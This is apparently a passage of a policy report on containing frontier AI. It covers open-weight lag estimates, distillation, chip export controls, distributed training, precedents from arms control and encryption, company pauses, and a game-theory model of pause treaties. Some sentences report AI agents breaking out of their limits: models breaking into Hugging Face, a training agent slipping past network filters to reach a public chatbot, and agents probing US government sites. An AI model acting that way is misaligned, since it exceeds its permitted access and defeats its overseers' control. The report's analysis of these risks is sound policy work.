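Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI deliberately retrained the model to perform malicious tasks and tested how dangerous an altered version could be. It concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models already available, and published it. This is a better test of the risk than measuring how often the original model refuses. However, Transformer objects that each new open model raises the level of danger that already exists, so the next developer can publish something slightly more dangerous and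 still pass the same test.

### Which aims each case achieved

The June 12 order was meant to contain Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by denying foreigners access. For the two weeks it lasted, nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. Use of Fable 5 is still restricted, because the new classifier blocks some requests that the model would have answered before. The order reversed nothing, since Anthropic kept the weights throughout, and it did not limit training of the next model.

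Once Kimi K3's weights were released on July 27, nobody could recall or contain the model. Governments can still punish people who use it for hacking or forbid certain businesses to use it, but they have to catch offenders one at a time. The release probably sped up progress, because other developers can now build on the weights.

| Aim | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | FTC deletion orders |
|---|---|---|---|
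| Reversing | No | No | For one company's models, if it told the truth |
| Slowing | No | No, and possibly the opposite | Hardly at all |
| Containing | Yes, for under three weeks | Only until the weights came out | No |
| Restricting use | Yes, through the new classifier | Only through the licence and general laws | Yes, for Rite Aid |

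## How fast capabilities spread and whether chip controls slow them

Nobody can recall the weights of a model like Kimi K3 once they are released, so containment can only work before then. How soon the release comes depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the same model at least four months behind the frontier and guessed six. Both could cite real test results because the measured lag depends heavily on what people test and which date they count from.

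### How researchers measure the lag

From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The standard was lenient. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

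An earlier Epoch AI estimate of this lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so on this index open models were not catching up with the frontier in early 2026.

Hacking skills matter more for the flaw-finder. In October, Barry put the lag for open-weight models at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind that figure. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

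In July, UK AISI measured open models as four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it used fewer networks than tasks. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a model whose weights came out in November was about level with a closed model from June, so the gap had stayed about the same. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a similar lag of 5.7 months, using 291 tasks.

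The longest estimates of how far open models trail closed ones come from tests whose questions are private. A spring 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had reached first. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports another long estimate, from US government testers.

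| Estimate | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| 17 benchmarks, spring 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, spring 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | General index, DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
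| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Hacking | 5.7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Developers can train on public test questions or very similar tasks, and developers of open models seem to do this more. Public tests therefore probably overstate how well open models perform compared with closed ones. Private tests may understate it, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Some developers of closed models have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests.

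Estimates of the lag also depend on when it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. No better open model had arrived by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The October estimate for hacking put the lag behind GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at six to seven months, but it was about four to five months when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, the date given in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The shorter figure is better for predicting when a new capability will spread, and the longer one for judging how well equipped an attacker with only open models is today.

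Skills also spread at different speeds. K3 did well on general tests, but when UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never built an attack that could run any code the attacker chose. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model can build complete attacks without human help. (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic, which sells a competing model.) So a defender can't rely on a large gap in one skill lasting long.

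*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open models take half as long to catch up with closed ones in each new generation. Open developers took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of AI agents. But Cloutier and colleagues chose the models and tests separately for each generation. Matching GPT-5.2, another closed model from the latest generation, took six months, well over half of 8.5. The lag may be shrinking, but three generations are too few to show that it halves each time.

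All these estimates count from a closed model's release, although its developer has had it for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, the delay before Fable 5's release was 114 days. By Raschka's count, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo came out 175 days after Fable 5 first reached the same level. Together, the two delays come to 289 days, or about nine and a half months, from the end of Mythos's training to Ergo's release. Open developers hold models back too, though usually not for as long. Defenders benefit from the extra months only if the developer gives them early access.

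### What distillation can transfer

One reason followers catch up within months is distillation. Suppose a Chinese company wants its own flaw-finder and can buy access to an American one. It would:

1. Collect a large number of programs and write requests about them.
2. Send the requests to the American model, perhaps through many accounts to avoid attention, and save the answers.
3. Check the answers automatically, for example by running each proposed attack on a test machine, and discard the failures.
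4. Train its own model to reproduce the answers that are left.

In the last step, the training algorithm adjusts the company's model to reduce

L = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the request, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the American model's answer, and *p* is the probability that the company's model gives that token. The sum runs over the whole answer. L gets smaller as the company's model becomes more likely to write the same answer.

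Distillation saves compute because finding good examples takes a lot of it. If the company used reinforcement learning instead, its model would have to learn from its own successes, and it might need about a thousand tries to find one flaw of a certain kind. The American model might supply an example immediately. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei argues that distillation lets China build better models than its chips would ordinarily allow, and so partly evades the chip bans.

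The company still needs a strong model to start from. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of collecting more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each (an invented figure), they total about 7 billion tokens. Moonshot trained its earlier model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, over 2,000 times as many. That many exchanges could teach a model how to approach a problem or use a tool, but most of its knowledge would have to come from ordinary pretraining, which takes a lot of chips.

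The company also can't copy what the American model doesn't output. Owners often hide their models' intermediate reasoning, and their safeguards block many hacking requests. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results at building attacks, which would make sense if K3 had learned from models that refused to demonstrate them.

It's hard to tell how much of the catching-up comes from distillation, because the 81% share that *Agreements Have a Clock* assigns to diffusion includes every way of learning from the leader. Epoch AI's data allow a rough check. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to GPT-5's 150 the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about an eleventh of GPT-5's 6.6 × 10²⁵. If training methods improve threefold a year, that explains only a factor of 1.7 over those six months. Distillation might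 account for the remaining factor of almost seven, but so might better training data, tuning to the tests or a mistake in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

Copying the leading model probably mattered less for GLM-5.3. Its hacking score came within five points of Claude Mythos Preview's about four months after Anthropic announced that model. Anthropic had given access to only about 200 organisations, so Z.ai is unlikely to have collected many of its answers. Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, according to noze. Z.ai may have used answers from GPT-5.5, which was on public sale, or it may just have rewarded its own model for successful attacks. A crackdown on distillation would probably lengthen the lag, but this case gives reason to doubt that it would add years.

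### What the chip controls cover

The other way to hold followers back is to limit their compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has moved the line several times:

- **October 2023:** The government banned the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules. Nvidia then designed an even weaker one, the H20.
- **April to August 2025:** The Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, then agreed to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue.
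- **May 2025:** The administration dropped a rule from the Biden administration that would have limited sales to most other countries as well.
- **December 2025 and January 2026:** President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government. The Commerce Department then began to consider H200 licences case by case, while keeping Nvidia's newest chips off limits.

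Separate rules restrict sales of chipmaking machines, which limits what Chinese factories can produce.

By December 2026, much of the argument in Congress was about enforcement. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) describes two loopholes that worry lawmakers. Chinese companies can get restricted chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, or they can use chips remotely. Remote use is harder to police at a border because no chip crosses it.

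Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that much of the questioning concerned Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company.

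In the written version of *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but Huang wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

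In his testimony, Nvidia's Jensen Huang accepted that chip smuggling happens, but he did not establish how much. Senators pressed him on the numbers, and *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) takes up the questions he left unanswered.

### How much compute China has

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, and that the amount of new capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If China's supply followed the same path with a delay, this sevenfold gap would put it about 2.2 years behind (ln 7.2 / ln 2.5). But China's best models are only months behind. One explanation is that a developer can match a rival's model with just enough chips for one good training run and the experiments leading up to it, even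 if the rival has many more.

In June 2025 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 of them that year. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If both figures are roughly right, the number of chips smuggled in 2024 was about 70% of the most Huawei could make in 2025. Both numbers have probably changed a lot since.

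Chinese developers have repeatedly named compute as a constraint. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of the team's resources, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research. A chip shortage is a convenient excuse for being behind, but this explanation fits Mowshowitz's judgement that K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining.

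### Two readings of strong Chinese models

Some people conclude from K3 that the controls have failed. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six- to eight-month gap. On this view, smuggling, remote access and more efficient training have made up for the missing chips, and the controls mainly encourage China to build its own chip industry.

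Defenders of the controls reply that the right comparison is with a world where Chinese companies could buy whatever chips they liked. Moonshot got close to the frontier with far fewer chips than its American rivals, so with as many chips it might have overtaken them. Anthropic argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. A lag of a few months doesn't show whether the controls work, because nobody can observe how long it would have been without them.

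American export rules don't limit the chips Amazon can use at home, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1, and Raschka puts it about three months behind K3.1 Pro. So access to chips can't be the only thing that determines the lag. But the comparison with Moonshot is imperfect, because Amazon may have cared more about making Ergo cheap than about making it as capable as possible, so more chips might still have helped Moonshot.

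Better data could separate the two readings:

- **The compute behind each Chinese model.** If Chinese developers match American models with a tenth of the compute, the controls are limiting them but efficiency is making up much of the difference. If they use just as much compute, the controls are leaking.
- **The number of smuggled and remotely used chips.** A few tens of thousands a year would be a nuisance for the controls. A million would largely defeat them.
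- **Changes in the lag after changes in policy.** If the controls work, the lag should grow after they tighten and shrink after they loosen. The effect would take time to appear, because companies keep using old chips for years.
- **The lag in different activities.** Working controls should hurt most where compute matters most, such as very large pretraining runs, experiments and serving millions of users.

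The last of these has the most evidence so far. That evidence supports the defenders of the controls, though it consists mostly of developers' own statements and one commentator's judgement. The controls seem to limit how much AI China can build and run more than how good its best model is. Limiting quantity matters in a contest between governments, where one side might want to run millions of copies. It does much less to stop a criminal group that needs only one copy of an open-weight model and a rented server.

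### Training across many small sites

Chip controls would also weaken if developers could train large models on chips scattered across many small sites. In an ordinary training run, the chips exchange data after every small update, which requires very fast connections. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, gives each site its own copy of the model. Each site trains its copy for hundreds of steps before sharing the changes with the other sites. In the researchers' tests, this cut communication 500-fold without making the model worse.

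In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens with computers on three continents. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the run took about

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations.

In March 2026 the Covenant project reported training a 72-billion-weight model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out at 5 × 10²³ operations. That is an eightfold increase in about 16 months, or roughly fivefold a year. Frontier training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so at these rates training over the internet would catch up only slowly. Kimi K2.5 took about 12 times as much compute as the Covenant model, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate.

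Memory is another obstacle. The draft treaty described earlier would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of fast memory, and training usually needs about 16 bytes per weight because the algorithm stores several running figures for each one. Such a site could therefore fit a model with about 80 billion weights during training, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Engineers can split a model between sites or move part of it to slower memory, but either would slow training.

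So far, training runs scattered across many sites have been too small to threaten controls on frontier pretraining. They are also a bigger problem for inspectors than for export controls, because scattering chips makes them harder to find but doesn't add to a country's supply. If China has a tenth of the world's AI compute, it still has a tenth after spreading its chips over a thousand buildings.

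Post-training is a more immediate worry. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is running the model to generate attempts, which separate sites can do with little communication. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-weight model this way in 2025. GLM-5.3 got its hacking skills from post-training alone, so a group with a good open-weight model might be able to add a dangerous skill on scattered chips long before anyone can pretrain a frontier model on them.

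## Whether rivals would keep to a limit

A limit on chips or training lasts only while the companies and governments that could break it choose not to. Their temptation to cheat depends on what they would need to do it, how much of it others could see, and how much they would gain. Earlier limits on technology differ widely on these points, and AI doesn't closely match any of them.

### Earlier limits on technology

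*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, questions the common claim that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed weapons designers and concluded that much of their skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and from colleagues and can't fully write it down. The Soviet Union had detailed descriptions of the American bomb from spies, and Britain had scientists who had helped to build it, but both countries took longer to make their own than the Americans had. If nobody designed or tested a weapon for a generation, the skill could die out, and a later government would have to reinvent much of it.

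Training a frontier model also takes tacit skill, so a halt of several decades might make the next one harder to build. It would not affect existing models, which people can run without knowing how to train them. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, so a saved model might preserve some of the skill that people had lost.

A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large enough for inspectors and satellites to find. Big data centres are similarly visible. But visibility didn't stop every country from building bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

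The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. A vaccine factory already had most of what the work needed, so outsiders saw almost nothing. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that Boris Yeltsin later admitted the violation while he was president of Russia.

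AI research on a few chips would be hard to detect. Scher hopes that whistleblowers would expose secret projects, but the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years despite its enormous staff. Rewards for informants are probably less useful in a country that informants can't leave.

The limit on heritable human gene editing, which changes embryos in ways their descendants inherit, has held better. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The editing tools are cheap, and nobody stopped him in time. But most scientists don't want to break this rule, because they would risk their careers for a procedure with few clear medical uses, and a country that abstains doesn't fall behind its rivals. Frontier AI offers much larger rewards, so disapproval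 alone would do less to deter developers.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Fairly few companies made them, and some could sell substitutes instead. Cheating also leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical, and others traced much of the rise to eastern China, where the chemical was a cheap ingredient for insulating foam. Emissions fell again after the authorities cracked down. A secret training run leaves no such trace for a distant air-sampling station to detect, and no existing substitute would give a country everything it hopes to get from frontier AI.

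### The failed controls on encryption

American encryption controls are the closest precedent for trying to contain software. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Whittaker (2024), president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, describes how the US government treated encryption systems as munitions in the early 1990s and required its permission to put them in widely distributed products. The mathematician Dan Bernstein had to sue for the right to publish an encryption program, Snuffle, without permission from the State Department.

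Companies weakened their products to sell them abroad. Exported web browsers typically used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. The American versions used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed computer time. Strong encryption was available abroad anyway. The email encryption program PGP had spread over the internet, and its supporters printed the source code as a book, which they could export legally for volunteers overseas to scan.

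The government then tried to keep its access to communications instead of keeping encryption scarce. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. The researcher Matt Blaze soon found a way for users to block that access. Schemes in which companies would hold the keys also failed. Online shops needed secure payments, and foreign customers had little reason to buy products with an American back door. In 1999 the government dropped nearly all the export controls.

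Whittaker suspects that officials could accept this partly because they had another source of information. Companies were collecting huge amounts of data about their users, which the government could ask for, though Whittaker admits to having no hard proof that this influenced the decision. If that's right, the spread of software wasn't the only reason the controls ended. (The dispute over government access to encrypted messages has since returned.)

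Encryption ran on ordinary computers, so the government had no scarce hardware to control. A published model is similarly hard to control because anyone who can afford to run it can do so, but training the next frontier model requires scarce hardware. In both cases, American companies could lose sales to foreign competitors if only the United States imposed limits.

| Technology | What was scarce | What outsiders could see | Who could gain by cheating |
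|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium; experienced designers | Large plants, test explosions | Governments that feared their rivals |
| Biological weapons | Some specialised skill | Very little | Governments whose rivals had disarmed |
| Heritable gene editing | Willing clinics and parents | Little until someone announced a birth | A few scientists and clinics |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Factories | Traces in the air | Manufacturers saving money |
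| Encryption software | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Foreign competitors and anyone wanting privacy |
| Frontier AI training | Advanced chips; experienced researchers | Large data centres | Companies and governments in a race |
| Small-scale AI research | Experienced researchers | Very little | The same companies and governments |
| Published AI weights | Hardware to run the largest models | Almost nothing | Anyone who wants the model |

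An agreement to limit large training runs would have some of the advantages of nuclear arms control, but a ban on research would have many of the problems of the Biological Weapons Convention. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. That seems plausible, because private companies compete to sell AI to the public, which they never did with nuclear weapons.

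### Companies that stopped by themselves

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice without an agreement. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on August 18 and added that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. New monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, and will keep doing so after the pause.

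OpenAI released a more dangerous model despite the pause. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, it judged that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It had launched the model, with stronger safeguards, by September 11.

In another incident, on September 20, an agent in training that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that automated monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and that OpenAI won't restart the affected run. On September 25 the company announced a pause in all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on October 1, according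 to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on September 28 that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

The two pauses lasted about 20 days in total. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its research on those days, which it didn't, it would have lost about 11% of a six-month lead. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if stopping meant losing first place. OpenAI was also responding to failures of its own systems, which it had reason to fix whatever its rivals did.

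Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, didn't match its August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But in response to incidents of its own over the summer, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement-learning set-ups and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. Chinese developers kept releasing models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

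The two leading American companies also take rivals into account in their policies. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards, whatever other companies did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, reasoning that the world could be less safe if careful developers stopped and careless ones continued. Under OpenAI's policy, as quoted by AINews, the company "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

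This reasoning is sensible for each company, but it makes every promise depend on the least careful competitor. By September OpenAI was looking for a way to avoid this problem. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman told staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. On November 30 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it.

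In September President Trump and President Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, which is less than agreeing to a limit. But Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump then ruled out "putting on brakes" because the United States was ahead.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for a year

Trump's objection depends on the assumption that a country loses its lead as soon as it slows down. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, calculates how long the lead would last and how long two rivals could keep an agreement to pause.

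In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which covers everything it learns from the leader. Its own research has speed *a*. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. So

follower's speed = *a* + δ*G*

While the leader keeps moving, the gap stays wide and the follower has plenty to learn. Once the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn each month, and near the end it has to rely on its own research. If the gap is *G*₀ when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

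*T* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀ ÷ *a*

Here *u* compares the contributions of diffusion and the follower's own research at the start. If *u* is 3.9 and the follower is six months behind, the formula gives 12 months. The table shows how the gap closes, with everything measured as a share of the original gap. It assumes for simplicity that the follower's own research doesn't speed up.

| Months after the leader halts | Gap remaining | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research |
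|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 13.2% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 31% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

At its original pace of 16.6% a month, the follower would have caught up in six months, which matches the estimate by Scher and colleagues for a pause by the United States alone.

However, the 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan takes it and the six-month lag from AI Futures Project, then works backwards to find how much diffusion would make them consistent. Diffusion would have to account for about 80% of the follower's initial progress in the simple version above, and 81% in the full model, where research accelerates. If the lag were eight months and the catch-up time still 12, the share in the simple version would be 58%.

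### How growing compute shortens an agreement

If both countries pause, either could still start a secret project. If the follower does, the leader has to discover the project and restart its own work before the follower overtakes it. The leader therefore has only as long to respond as the follower needs to catch up.

The time a follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks during the pause, even while both countries comply. The model assumes that both keep adding chips and that their compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after two years has the same gap to close as on the first day, but its research goes four times as fast.

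To see when cheating becomes worthwhile, the model gives each country a payoff for each outcome:

- 2.5 if both countries pause
- 3.2 for a country that advances while the other does nothing
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 for a country that waits while the other advances

Without monitoring, two rival countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a mutual pause to a race. Monitoring changes this because a country caught cheating ends up in the race. If inspectors would detect an active secret project *m* times a month on average, and must detect it within *w* months for the other country to respond in time, their chance of doing so is 1 − e^(−*mw*).

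Compliance pays at least as well as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*))

which requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. This is only a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time. But the less time there is to respond, the more intensive the monitoring must be, and monitoring is expensive. The model sets its cost to each country at 27*m*. Since a country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, it won't pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

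| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring cost needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost them more than the agreement is worth.

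If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the agreement holds until month 25.5. The research makes cooperation less dangerous and so more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8. The model stops there because the planned pause is 36 months, and a project started any later couldn't catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the first day.

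### Which assumptions move the dates

All these dates follow from inputs that Gan chose or borrowed, so they are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The values each country places on survival and on control of advanced AI are not based on evidence, and neither is the monitoring cost of 27. The following table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Last month in which the agreement holds |
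|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model stops |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| The leader needs 2 months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower gets none of its progress from diffusion | Never holds |
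| The leader would win 60% of control in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |
| Reaching the model's final level of AI takes 36 months at full speed, not 18 | 19.1 |

When Gan varied five inputs separately, compute growth and the monitoring cost changed the date most. The monitoring cost has the wider range. If it is more than 74% above the assumed figure, the agreement can't start, and if it is half the assumed figure, the agreement lasts until cheating would be pointless. Better inspection technology could therefore matter more than careful treaty wording, but nobody has measured what adequate inspections would cost.

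The follower's own research ability matters about as much. It isn't clear how much Chinese developers depend on American ones, but GLM-5.3's improvement through post-training suggests they can do a good deal themselves. A follower that keeps pace mainly through its own research doesn't slow much when the leader halts, so the leader has less time to respond.

A crackdown on distillation could still slow the follower. If a policy halves diffusion and leaves the follower's own research unchanged, the catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, raises it from 12 months to 13.3 months.

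Compute growth is also partly a choice. The draft treaty would let its governing council cap chip production. If compute stopped growing, the catch-up time in this model would stop falling. A cap would also hurt everyone who uses existing AI systems, since those systems run on the same chips.

The model's standard for deterrence is low. At the minimum level of monitoring that meets it, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. That is enough because the model assumes governments compare average payoffs. A cautious government might insist that a secret project have only a 10% chance of success. With 12 months to respond, that would take six times as much monitoring and cost 5.2, more than the 1.5 that either country gains by cooperating.

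In the model, being overtaken is also a serious loss in itself. In one run, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader during the pause, but the leader still reaches the model's final level of AI first, in month 39.6. Cheating is therefore attractive only if a temporary lead is useful, perhaps for a military or cyber operation.

Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on an even larger assumption, that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI as well. If it does, a 24-month mutual pause with continued safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If both countries go on to finish, the chance falls only from 99% to 79%.

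### How an agreement might end

A pause that grows harder to keep needs a planned ending. Finke looked at earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that lists conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions deal mostly with countries that want to leave early.

Those exits have often caused trouble. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that the treaty kept it from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. Many countries still don't accept that North Korea validly left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, without formally withdrawing.

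Finke considers several conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training compute. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't show whether the danger has passed, and companies could spend the wait preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge progress in safety more accurately, but governments may not want outsiders to decide when they can resume. A long period without serious AI incidents would be some evidence of safety, but it wouldn't establish that more capable models were safe, and anyone who wanted to prolong the limit could cause an incident. Waiting for a single global AI project would let its members balance progress against safety, but could give a veto to any country whose participation was essential.

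Finke recommends combining some of these. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the countries couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The ozone treaties also developed in stages, with countries committing to research in 1985 and accepting binding cuts two years later. For AI, the limit would come first because the technology moves much faster.

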